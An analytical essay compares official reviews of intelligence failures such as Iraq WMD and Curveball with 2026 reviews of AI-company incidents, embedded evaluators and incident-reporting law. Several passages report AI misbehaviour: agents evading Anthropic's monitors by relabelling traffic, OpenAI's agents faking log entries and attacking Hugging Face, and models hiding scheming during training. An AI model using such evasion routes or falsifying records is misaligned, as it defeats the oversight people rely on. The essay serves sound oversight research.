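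Sir John Chilcot, who had served on Butler's committee, led the Iraq Inquiry (2016), which had the widest terms of the inquiries. It examined events from the first discussion of military action to the departure of British troops, and found that Blair had gone to war before exhausting diplomacy. According to Thornton's *Chilcot report system under strain*, it also concluded that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that the intelligence did not put his claims "beyond doubt", and that ministers should have discussed eleven important decisions collectively.

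Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, found little in Chilcot's report that scholars did not already know, though he thought its level of detail was unsurpassed. The wider terms of reference thus changed the official account of who was responsible more than the account of what had happened. They also made the work much slower. Butler finished in under six months, while Chilcot took seven years and reported nine years after Blair left office.

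### One source, several inquiries

The case of Curveball, an Iraqi source in Germany, shows how much each inquiry could add. He claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. German intelligence questioned him and sent summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which summarized them again for analysts. Only one American met him before the war, once, and came away sceptical. In 2011 Curveball admitted to a British newspaper that he had made the story up.

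In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council as part of the case against Iraq. According to the National Security Archive, the Senate committee and the Silberman–Robb commission both found that Powell's claim about biological weapons relied mainly on Curveball. The Senate committee also published an e-mail in which a superior told someone who had questioned the use of Curveball in the speech that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said".

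The WMD Commission looked more closely at how the source was checked, and criticized the Defense Intelligence Agency for failing to establish whether he was reliable. Several intelligence professionals had expressed serious doubts about him, but readers of the October estimate could not tell how heavily it relied on him. CIA officials then failed to pass on new doubts before Powell's speech, even though Powell was trying to remove every questionable claim. The commission's terms of reference allowed it to trace this failure up to Powell, but not to examine what the White House did with the claim.

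Butler added that the laboratory the source described could not have produced stocks of the agent in question. He also found that doubts had since arisen about a high proportion of Britain's other human sources on Iraq, and blamed this partly on long chains of informants and weak checking within MI6. Chilcot's team reported that one source had described glass spheres filled with poison gas. MI6 considered this account credible, though it noticed a close resemblance to a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

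None of these errors depended on anyone giving in to political pressure. Jervis describes how analysts could reason in a circle. Some CIA officers who handled reports thought analysts should judge a source by whether his information matched other evidence. Curveball's did, so he seemed reliable, and because he seemed reliable, his reports strengthened the beliefs they matched. He may have found some of his material on the internet. His reporting on biological weapons even led analysts of chemical weapons to raise their estimates.

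### Jervis's objection to the inquiries

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had advised the CIA since the 1970s, thought the inquiries had made some of the same mistakes as the analysts. The inquiries inferred that the analysts' reasoning must have been bad because their answer was wrong. He criticised the Senate committee most because it almost always treated the inferences that proved correct as the reasonable ones. He suggested asking whether the committee would have written the same report if the invaders had found the weapons. It would not have, although the analysts' reasoning would have been the same. This is the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in judgements of surgeons.

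Jervis also objected that the inquiries made few comparisons. The Senate committee blamed "groupthink", but he suspected that analysts agree just as much when they are right. An inquiry that looks only at failures cannot show whether agreement causes them. He pointed out that the inquiries had also neglected to compare countries. Apparently every country's intelligence service believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, even where the government opposed the war, so pressure from the White House cannot have been necessary for the mistake. The American agencies had also resisted strong pressure to link Iraq to al-Qaeda.

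This criticism is a little unfair to Butler and the Silberman–Robb commission, because both studied successes. The commission found that the agencies had correctly assessed Libya's nuclear and chemical programmes, and credited new ways of collecting information. That supports its view that poor collection was a major cause of the Iraq failure. But it does not show whether the analysts working on Libya questioned their assumptions more than those working on Iraq, or simply had better information.

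Jervis's third complaint is that critics seldom work out what a better analyst would have concluded. He thinks such an analyst would have been less certain but would still have thought that Iraq probably had the weapons. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, had the money and scientists to make more, and seemed to have no other reason to obstruct inspectors. Jervis compares the evidence to a case that is strong enough for a civil court but not for a criminal one.

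Some invented numbers show how much the analysts' confidence should have changed. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and had found no such weapons by the time of the invasion. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure beforehand that Iraq had them. The analyst's confidence afterwards depends on how likely the inspectors were to miss weapons that Iraq had hidden:

| Chance that inspectors would miss hidden weapons | Confidence after they found none |
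|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 5% | 31% |

An analyst who believed that Iraq could hide everything would have learned nothing from the inspections. One who thought the inspectors had an 80% chance of finding hidden weapons would have become much less sure that Iraq had them, but would still have thought it likely. Only an analyst with great confidence in the inspectors would have correctly concluded that Iraq had none.

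The agencies came close to the case in the first row of the table. They took Iraqi deception for granted and, according to Jervis, never asked what evidence would show that there was nothing to hide. One CIA memo treated years of fruitless searches by inspectors as a sign that Iraq had hidden its biological production units well.

### The earlier review of Iran

Jervis had found a similar problem in 1979, when he reviewed why the CIA had been slow to see that the Shah of Iran might fall. Its analysts assumed that the Shah would use force if the protests became serious, so they could take his restraint as a sign that he was not in serious danger. By the time they were clearly wrong, it was too late to give a warning. According to Defense Media Network, the analysts also did not realize how strongly the American government was pressing the Shah not to respond with force.

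His terms of reference were also narrow, covering only the CIA's analytical centre from mid-1977 to 7 November 1978 and leaving out the collection of information, the influence of policy and the competence of individuals. Bruce Clarke, who ran the centre, distributed the review in December 1979 and urged every analyst to read it carefully. Whatever they learned evidently did not last, because 23 years later analysts writing about Iraq again relied on a belief they had no way of disproving.

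Some of Jervis's objections also apply to his own Iran review. He acknowledges that he cannot properly test what causes failure because both of his cases are failures, although comparisons within each case can make some explanations more plausible than others.

### Could the agencies have avoided the errors?

Many people think Jervis is too forgiving. The Silberman–Robb commission found errors in technical analysis that should have been caught at the time, including a failure to detect obvious forgeries. It also criticized the agencies for not considering that Saddam might have ended his programmes. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’* argues that the inspectors in Iraq were right and that the Energy Department had already debunked the claim about the aluminium tubes.

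The tubes are the best evidence for this view because some experts reached the right answer from the same information. A CIA analyst who had worked in the enrichment industry immediately concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. His superiors sent this conclusion to policymakers before other agencies had analysed the evidence. Specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, but an army intelligence centre wrongly advised that they were also a poor choice for rockets. The centre had overlooked the Italian rocket that Iraq was copying.

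An interagency group existed to settle such disputes, but it never ruled on this one, partly because the CIA and the Energy Department had quarrelled about centrifuges for years. Tenet apparently did not know about the disagreement until the agencies were writing the estimate. Even without knowing the outcome of the war, anyone could see that this was a bad way to handle an important technical question.

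The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Jervis could not establish why. The State Department's bureau came closest to the truth, but it said only that the evidence was inadequate. It too believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire the means to build them.

The Silberman–Robb commission conceded that an estimate based openly on Saddam's past conduct would still have been wrong, though "far more defensible", so it disagrees with Jervis less than its language suggests. Both make a good case that the agencies could have claimed less certainty, but neither shows that they could have discovered the truth before the war.

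The failure hardest to excuse was that the British and American agencies did not re-evaluate their intelligence in early 2003, as inspections kept producing generally negative results. Butler was surprised that the British agencies had not. Jervis suspects that American analysts stopped examining the evidence seriously once they realized war was coming. If so, this was political influence that the inquiries could easily miss, because nobody had to ask an analyst to change anything. In his article on Chilcot's report, Jervis wrote that the same explanation was plausible but unproven for Britain, and regretted that the inquiry had not addressed it.

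Jervis thinks Bush would have wanted to invade even if the estimate had been more cautious, but might have lost the support of Powell, many Democrats and many Labour politicians. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a blog post by another scholar, criticizes Jervis for holding the agencies responsible for the weapons error and argues that intelligence failures cannot be blamed for the decision to invade. Jervis also thinks the failure was not responsible for the invasion.

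### What happened to earlier recommendations

Many insiders told the Silberman–Robb commission that the intelligence agencies had "an almost perfect record of resisting external recommendations". The political scientist Amy Zegart had measured something close to this. For her book *Spying Blind*, she tracked the proposals in twelve unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001. The studies made 514 recommendations, of which 340 concerned intelligence. By the time of the attacks of 11 September 2001, their fate was as follows:

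| Outcome | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Partly implemented | 30 | 9% |
| Implemented to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Even the 10% figure is generous, because most of the fully implemented proposals only asked for more study of a problem, according to *9/11*, a blog post in which Zegart (2007) answered her critics. She had spent two years compiling the figures herself, whereas the IMF's auditors track its evaluators' recommendations every year.

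Zegart acknowledged that some commissions exist to deflect blame and that some of the proposals look short-sighted today. Agencies could not have adopted every proposal, because nine studies recommended more aggressive use of human spies and one recommended less. Some studies also appeared too late for agencies to do much before the attacks, but the four that published all or part of their work in 2000 or 2001 account for only 42 of the 340 recommendations. Even if nobody had acted on those 42, excluding them would lower the share with no action only from 79% to 76%.

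She used her count to answer the charge that critics of the agencies were relying on hindsight. Of the recommendations, 84% concerned four problems: sharing information, working together, setting priorities and recruiting human sources. Investigators found the same four problems after the attacks, so the count is good evidence that people knew about them beforehand. It does not show that fixing them would have stopped the attacks, which would require the kind of evidence Jervis asks for.

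### What changed after Iraq

Governments responded more warmly to the Iraq inquiries. Blair told Parliament that he fully accepted Butler's conclusions. According to RFE/RL, Bush said he shared the Silberman–Robb commission's central conclusion that the intelligence agencies needed fundamental change. In June 2005, the White House endorsed 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations.

Congress passed the largest reform, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, in December 2004, before the commission had finished and mainly in response to the inquiry into the 11 September attacks. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies, which had previously been the job of the head of the CIA. This addressed one cause of the dispute about the tubes, because Tenet had run both the CIA and the system meant to settle its disagreements with other agencies. But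 the WMD Commission warned that the director had broad responsibilities and "only ambiguous authorities".

The act also required the new director to have the agencies consider alternative explanations and to make someone responsible for the quality of analysis. The director's office turned these requirements into Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Several of its standards correspond closely to the failures over Iraq:

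| Analysts must | Failure over Iraq |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of their sources | Readers of the estimate could not tell how much depended on Curveball |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Beliefs based on Saddam's past looked like findings from secret evidence |
| Analyse alternatives | Nobody proposed that Saddam had stopped |
| Explain how a judgement has changed, or why it has not | The agencies did not reassess after the inspections |

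The revised directive also assigns percentage ranges to terms for probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Butler had found that officials read a subtle difference into "likely" and "probable", although British intelligence used the words interchangeably. Analysts are no longer allowed to combine a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The 2002 estimate did this when it expressed moderate confidence that Iraq was "likely" to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009.

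Attaching numbers to words like "likely" lets others check the analysts' record. If analysts call 100 independent events "likely", about 55 to 80 should happen. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked about 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts this way, and reported in 2014 that the forecasts were well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. Unlike most inquiries, they counted successes as well as failures. But they studied only Canadian forecasts and did not compare forecasts from before and after a reform, so their result cannot show that Directive 203 made American analysis more accurate.

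Other evidence of improvement is thin. Published American estimates now explain their terms, but most estimates remain secret. In *Reforming Intelligence*, Stimson and Habeck describe widespread agreement that more remained to be done. Critics of the 2004 act had warned about the director's awkward position and the agencies' difficulty in learning from failure, and Stimson and Habeck thought later missteps had made these warnings more credible.

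### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

Israel had adopted a more direct remedy for unchallenged assumptions three decades earlier. Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, when Israeli military intelligence was confident that war was unlikely. After a state inquiry into the failure, the Agranat Commission, military intelligence set up a small review department to argue against prevailing assessments. People often call it *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". Its officers can send their papers directly to senior commanders and political leaders, without the approval of the analysts they criticize.

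According to Israeli press reports, the unit's head warned in writing more than once in September 2023 that Hamas, the armed group ruling Gaza, might soon start a confrontation. Senior officers still believed that Israel had deterred Hamas. Hamas attacked on 7 October and killed about 1,200 people.

That one outcome is not enough to judge the unit by, since it may have given many warnings over the years that proved wrong. But its record in 2023 suggests that Israel's reform protected people who disagreed without making anyone act on what they wrote. The State Department's dissent on the tubes also went unheeded, although it appeared in the estimate itself. Unlike the State Department's specialists, officers in a standing devil's advocate unit have to argue the opposite view whatever the evidence, so a commander who receives a warning from them cannot easily tell whether they believe it.

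## The reviews compared on independence, scope and adoption

The reviewed body had some control over almost every review described so far. The table compares their main terms. Where no harmful event prompted a review, the time is measured from the claim.

| Review | Commissioned by | Paid by | Scope set by | Access | Who could cut material | Time to report | Recommendations tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
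| Anthropic on its contractor traffic (2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Own records | Anthropic | About 4 months after the gap closed | No outside check reported |
| METR on Anthropic's earlier risk reports (2025 to May 2026) | Anthropic, with METR | METR | Anthropic's text | Drafts, withheld passages, written answers | Anthropic, at least in its own reports | About 10 weeks for the first | Only through later reviews |
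| METR on Anthropic's misalignment section (October 2026) | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic's text | Internal version of the report | Anthropic, with a veto | About 2 months | No |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic (November 2026) | Anthropic, with METR | METR | Both | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic | About 3 months | Not yet |
| Outside team on Google DeepMind's scheming case (2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly the team | Published case | Nobody, apparently | The following year | No |
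| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's agents (2026) | OpenAI, with METR | METR | Both | 6 days on site, about 1,300 records | OpenAI | 6 weeks | METR later tested one fix |
| Anthropic on its cyber tests (2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Own records | Anthropic | 6 days after discovery, revised 6 weeks later | METR review pending |
| AISI on its cyber test (2026) | AISI | AISI | AISI | Own records | AISI | 10 days, then 3 months for causes | METR review pending |
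| Nimrod Review (2009) | Defence Secretary | Ministry of Defence | Defence Secretary | Wide but voluntary | Nobody, apparently | 3 years | Partly, by the new regulator |
| Barr on Silicon Valley Bank (2023) | Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve | Barr | Full supervisory records | Federal Reserve | 7 weeks | By the Fed itself |
| Bernanke on forecasting (2024) | Bank of England's Court | The Bank | The Court | About 60 interviews, committee meetings | Nobody, apparently | About 18 months after the inflation peak | By the Bank itself |
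| IMF's evaluators on the financial crisis (2011) | The office itself | IMF | The office | Right to documents | The Board, in exceptional cases | More than 2 years | Yearly, by internal auditors |
| Senate committee on Iraq (2004 and 2008) | The committee | Congress | The committee | Legal powers, sometimes disputed | Government, for secrets | 16 months, then 5 years | No |
| Butler (2004) | UK government | UK government | UK government | Secret assessments | Government, for secrets | 16 months | One government progress report |
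| Silberman–Robb (2005) | US president | US government | US president | Secret files, hundreds of interviews | Government, for secrets | 2 years | Official reply, no lasting count |
| Chilcot (2016) | UK prime minister | UK government | UK prime minister | Secret files, witnesses | Government, for secrets | 13 years | No |

### Four kinds of independence

Four questions help distinguish the ways a reviewer can be independent: whether someone other than the reviewed body chose the reviewers, whether their funding came from elsewhere, whether they could demand records or only request them, and whether they decided what to publish.

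| Review | Appointment | Money | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Except for secrets |
| IMF's evaluators | Partly, through the Board | Partly, through the Board | Yes, with exceptions | Usually |
| METR at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Barr | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bernanke | No | No | No | Apparently |
| Nimrod Review | No | No | No | Apparently |

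The Nimrod Review ranks low on formal independence, yet it was the harshest of the reviews. Haddon-Cave's terms of reference required him to assess responsibility, and as a barrister he did not depend on the air force for his career. The Senate committee had far more formal independence, but only from the intelligence agencies. It was not independent of the politicians who had used the agencies' reports, which helps explain why it was so slow to examine what politicians had said.

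Money seems to have mattered least. METR takes no fee, yet it had less control over its published text than Haddon-Cave, who was reviewing his own client. This is only suggestive, because the cases are few and very different.

Access and publication mattered more. The outside team that reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming case could find flaws in its reasoning but could not look for facts the company had left out. METR learned a great deal when it assessed AI research at Anthropic but could publish only part of what it learned.

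METR does have one useful protection, the right to tell readers whether the redactions matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that none of the four companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the text said so. METR could not state this in its November assessment of Anthropic, so readers know that they have to take more of that assessment on trust.

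However, outside reviewers do not always check whether the company's redactions are justified. METR checked them for Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. For the February 2026 report, METR relied partly on non-public evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it from the public.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic gave the team's six members equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and kept the power to require some sensitive findings to be redacted. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026)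 reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's conclusions. That is an improvement on the October review of its misalignment section, which Anthropic could have blocked.

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

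An earlier trial supports the case for access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking Anthropic's monitoring. The employee found that the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could avoid them entirely by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. Someone reading a risk report would have had almost no chance of discovering this flaw. METR said that some of the weaknesses the employee found would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

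METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. After people described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, METR denied this in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* and wrote that it had not meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

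The sharpest critic is Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, is too small, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. The charge of closeness rests partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules that govern accountants would require METR to withdraw. Gyges also traces some of METR's recent funding, through a RAND programme, to a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, and points out that free use of models is worth a lot of money.

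METR's work at OpenAI has raised similar doubts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

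METR does not appear to be protecting friends. It found Anthropic's February claim about automated research unsupported and called the evidence in the August misalignment section far from adequate. These criticisms are good evidence that METR's published findings are impartial, but weaker evidence that its choice of what to look for is, because readers cannot see that choice. Anthropic's own test of independence may be stricter than the company intended. Anthropic says an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates, but METR can do this work only while companies give it access.

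Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees at METR, compared with thousands at Anthropic. The IMF's evaluation office is even smaller than METR and shows that a small reviewer can be useful if it picks its subjects well, though it cannot review everything.

The cases suggest that the lack of lasting authority is the most serious objection, though Gyges treats it as the least serious. OpenAI kept its staff's conduct out of the investigation, and Anthropic refused to give even a parliamentary committee a confidential copy of METR's full report. Neither decision was related to METR employees' personal connections.

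Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects, correctly, that bank supervisors have legal authority, but the Fed's supervisors had that authority at Silicon Valley Bank and still did too little about what they found. Legal authority would help an evaluator who wants to press a point, but it would not make an evaluator willing to press one.

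OpenAI has not gone as far as Anthropic. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise. METR, for example, will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within it.

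Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This condition would seriously handicap a post-mortem, because conversations are often the only evidence of why people believed a claim, and OpenAI would control most of what the public learned about that.

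Cotra (2026) works at METR and helped lead the investigation at OpenAI, but in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* she argues that it is too early to describe evaluators' work as "verifying" or "auditing". She says companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence, as scientists do, and to publish enough of it for readers to reach their own conclusions.

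She gives three reasons. Competitors, who find it hard to share details privately, could learn which safety methods work. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the argument about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The last of these is the best reply to Gyges, because a reader who can see the evidence has less need to know who is friends with whom. But it depends on companies allowing publication. Under Anthropic's plan, the public has to trust METR about evidence that only METR has seen, as readers of the November assessment did. If material has to stay secret, somebody must judge it on the public's behalf, and it still matters who appoints that person.

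### The transportation safety board

People who find voluntary reviews too weak often point to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take the wreckage, and subpoena records and witnesses. The board cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. No one can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives witnesses one less reason to keep quiet.

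The board has only about 400 staff, so it borrows expertise from those involved. It lets organizations join an investigation as "parties", typically the airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Parties send technical experts, never lawyers or insurers. They help collect the facts and may propose findings, but the board's staff do the analysis and write the report. In 1999 researchers at RAND warned that parties facing large lawsuits have an incentive to steer an investigation. Competing interests are a partial safeguard, since the airline and the manufacturer would usually each prefer the other to be at fault.

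The board can remove a party that breaks its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had released information about the crash without permission. The investigation continued because it did not depend on Tesla's consent, whereas METR could not have continued its work at OpenAI without the company's consent.

The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends it, giving a timetable or its reasons for refusing. The board grades the replies and keeps a recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up. It has made over 15,000 recommendations, and recipients have adopted more than 80% of them.

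That figure is more convincing than the World Bank's even higher score because the board, not the recipient, decides what counts as adoption. But it does not show how long adoption takes, which can be decades. The board began pressing for automatic braking on trains after a collision in 1969, and American railways finished installing it on the required lines in 2020. Private companies do not even have to answer the board's recommendations. In 2017 the board sent recommendations on driver-assistance systems to six carmakers. Five replied, but Tesla still had not two and a half years later.

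AI incidents differ from air crashes in several ways. A crash is hard to hide, but nobody outside Anthropic could have known about its contractor gap. Aircraft must carry standardized flight recorders, whereas AI companies choose what to log, and OpenAI's agents faked some of the entries in their records. The evidence is also on the developer's computers, and an agency that seized a leading model would need a very secure place to store and run it.

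Parties to an AI investigation would also be weaker than parties to an air crash investigation. After a crash, several organizations with opposing interests know how the aircraft worked, but in most AI cases one company built the model, ran the test and kept the records. Hugging Face could have been a useful party to the OpenAI investigation because it had its own servers to examine. The contractor gap had no victim that could have served as a party.

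The board typically takes a year or more to finish a report, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model several times. The delay matters less when reviewing how people reached a judgement, because the same staff and methods often carry over to the next model. A bigger difference is that the FAA can turn the board's advice into binding rules for every airline, while no American agency has comparable authority over AI models.

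### What a narrow scope leaves out

Several reviews left the fixes out of their scope. For about two months, the public had only OpenAI's own statements about its fixes, until outsiders tested one of them. A reviewer who has just traced how a system failed is well placed to judge whether a fix would have prevented the failure.

A review that excludes training leaves out a likely cause of misbehaviour. Anthropic had the records to link Mythos 5's misbehaviour to its training, while AISI could only suspect a connection. Charnock and colleagues explain that tests on a finished model may not be enough, because a model can show signs of scheming partway through training and then stop showing them once it has learned to leave the reasoning unstated or word it innocently. They suggest that evaluators test versions saved during training and check a random sample of the training exercises. Apollo's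 work at OpenAI will include some of this.

Reviews most often leave out leaders' decisions, and the terms of reference for both the Bernanke review and President Bush's commission excluded them. In both cases, investigators fully described the experts' mistakes long before anyone officially examined their superiors' choices, if anyone did. This may make technical staff look more responsible than they were, and the organization learns how to improve its forecasts or tests but not when to distrust them.

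A review with a broad scope does not have to be slow. Haddon-Cave was much quicker than Chilcot, though he had a smaller subject and another inquiry's findings to build on. Splitting a review into parts can also save time, as when AISI published the facts first and the causes later. But the second part may never come, or may come too late to matter, as happened with the Senate committee's second phase.

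### Replies, deadlines and repeat reviews

Replying publicly is the easiest part of adoption, and a warm reply, like the Bank of England's to Bernanke, does not mean that the difficult changes will follow quickly. A deadline is more useful because outsiders can see when an organisation misses it. The IMF can count its overdue actions only because each has a target date. Most of the AI companies' promises have no dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether those promises are overdue.

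Even completed actions may change little, as the IMF's auditors acknowledge, so repeat reviews help. Twelve years passed between Stockton's review of the Bank of England and Bernanke's, but METR can review an AI company again within months. It can then check whether the company's new evidence is good, which it cannot learn from a management response.

Until recently nobody had counted how often AI companies respond to outside findings. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, covers 449 evaluation reports on frontier models from March 2023 to August 2026. They found 1,120 distinct findings and narrowed them down:

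| Findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse, about an identifiable model or developer, and a possible safety hazard | 211 | |
| Of these, led to some documented response in public policy | 40 | 19% of 211 |
| Of these, met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate company response | 25 | 14% of 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 | 86% of 179 |

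Only one of the 40 policy responses was binding.

The 14% is a minimum, because the study counted a company only if it publicly documented a specific change, such as a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a problem without saying so publicly would count as having done nothing. For example, before publishing its first sabotage report, Anthropic fixed some of the problems that METR had found in it. Such fixes appear in the evaluator's account, if anywhere, and might not meet the study's definition.

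Comparing the 14% with the transportation board's 80% would also be unfair, because the board addresses a recommendation to a named recipient and asks for a reply, while an AI evaluation may report a weakness without proposing a remedy. The study does show that the public usually cannot tell whether a company acted. Casper and his colleagues conclude that formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, like those in other industries, could make companies more consistent.

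Charnock, Casper and colleagues propose such an arrangement. A named senior employee would answer for the company's response, evaluators would report at least quarterly and list what remained undone, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board of directors and eventually to a government body. So far these are suggestions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear authority for decisions.

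### Who could order a review in December 2026

Three laws set most of the rules for reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice describes those duties in detail for companies that sign it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

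| Law | What a developer must report | How fast | Must it revise its safety argument after an incident? | Who can compel an outside inquiry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", most of them involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No, though it must review its safety framework yearly | Nobody under the act, though the attorney general can sue |
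| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours | No, though it must review its framework yearly | Nobody under the act, though a new state office will oversee developers |
| EU AI Act and its code | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Yes, under the code, if the incident undermines the argument | The European Commission |

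The American definitions fit the incidents of 2026 poorly. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents had faked entries in their own records during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could argue for or against applying this provision. OpenAI did disclose the incident quickly, going public the day after it linked the attack to its agents.

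Anthropic's contractor gap is even harder to address under these laws. A published claim rested on a false premise, but as far as anyone knows the gap caused no incident, so there was nothing to report. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption would protect most honest mistakes.

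The European code comes closest to regulating the claim itself. A company must give the Commission a written justification for accepting a model's risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, which are in effect validity conditions. If the company has reason to think the justification has failed, it must update the report. The code lists serious incidents and near misses as examples of what should prompt an update. A gap like Anthropic's could require one, although the public might never see the update because the full reports go to the Commission.

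The Commission is also the only authority with clear power to bring in outside reviewers. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Since 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

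These powers have gaps. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased research model ran most of the agents involved in the attack. The Commission can evaluate models, but this power does not clearly extend to questioning the managers who approved a claim. A Nimrod-style review of who believed what would therefore still depend largely on cooperation.

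Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to Charnock and colleagues. The audit checks whether a company has complied with the law, including its duty to publish a safety framework, so a company could pass and still be wrong about its model. Auditors of British military safety cases similarly used to confirm that people had followed the process.

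Congress has discussed something similar for the whole country. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A separate House bill in June would have made developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, and no federal law of this kind appears to have passed since.

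The FRONTIER Act could also leave less oversight than there is now, because it would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that nothing in the bill ties the override to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties, the override would remain. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a modified version of the bill, in a leaked draft from Anthropic, was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

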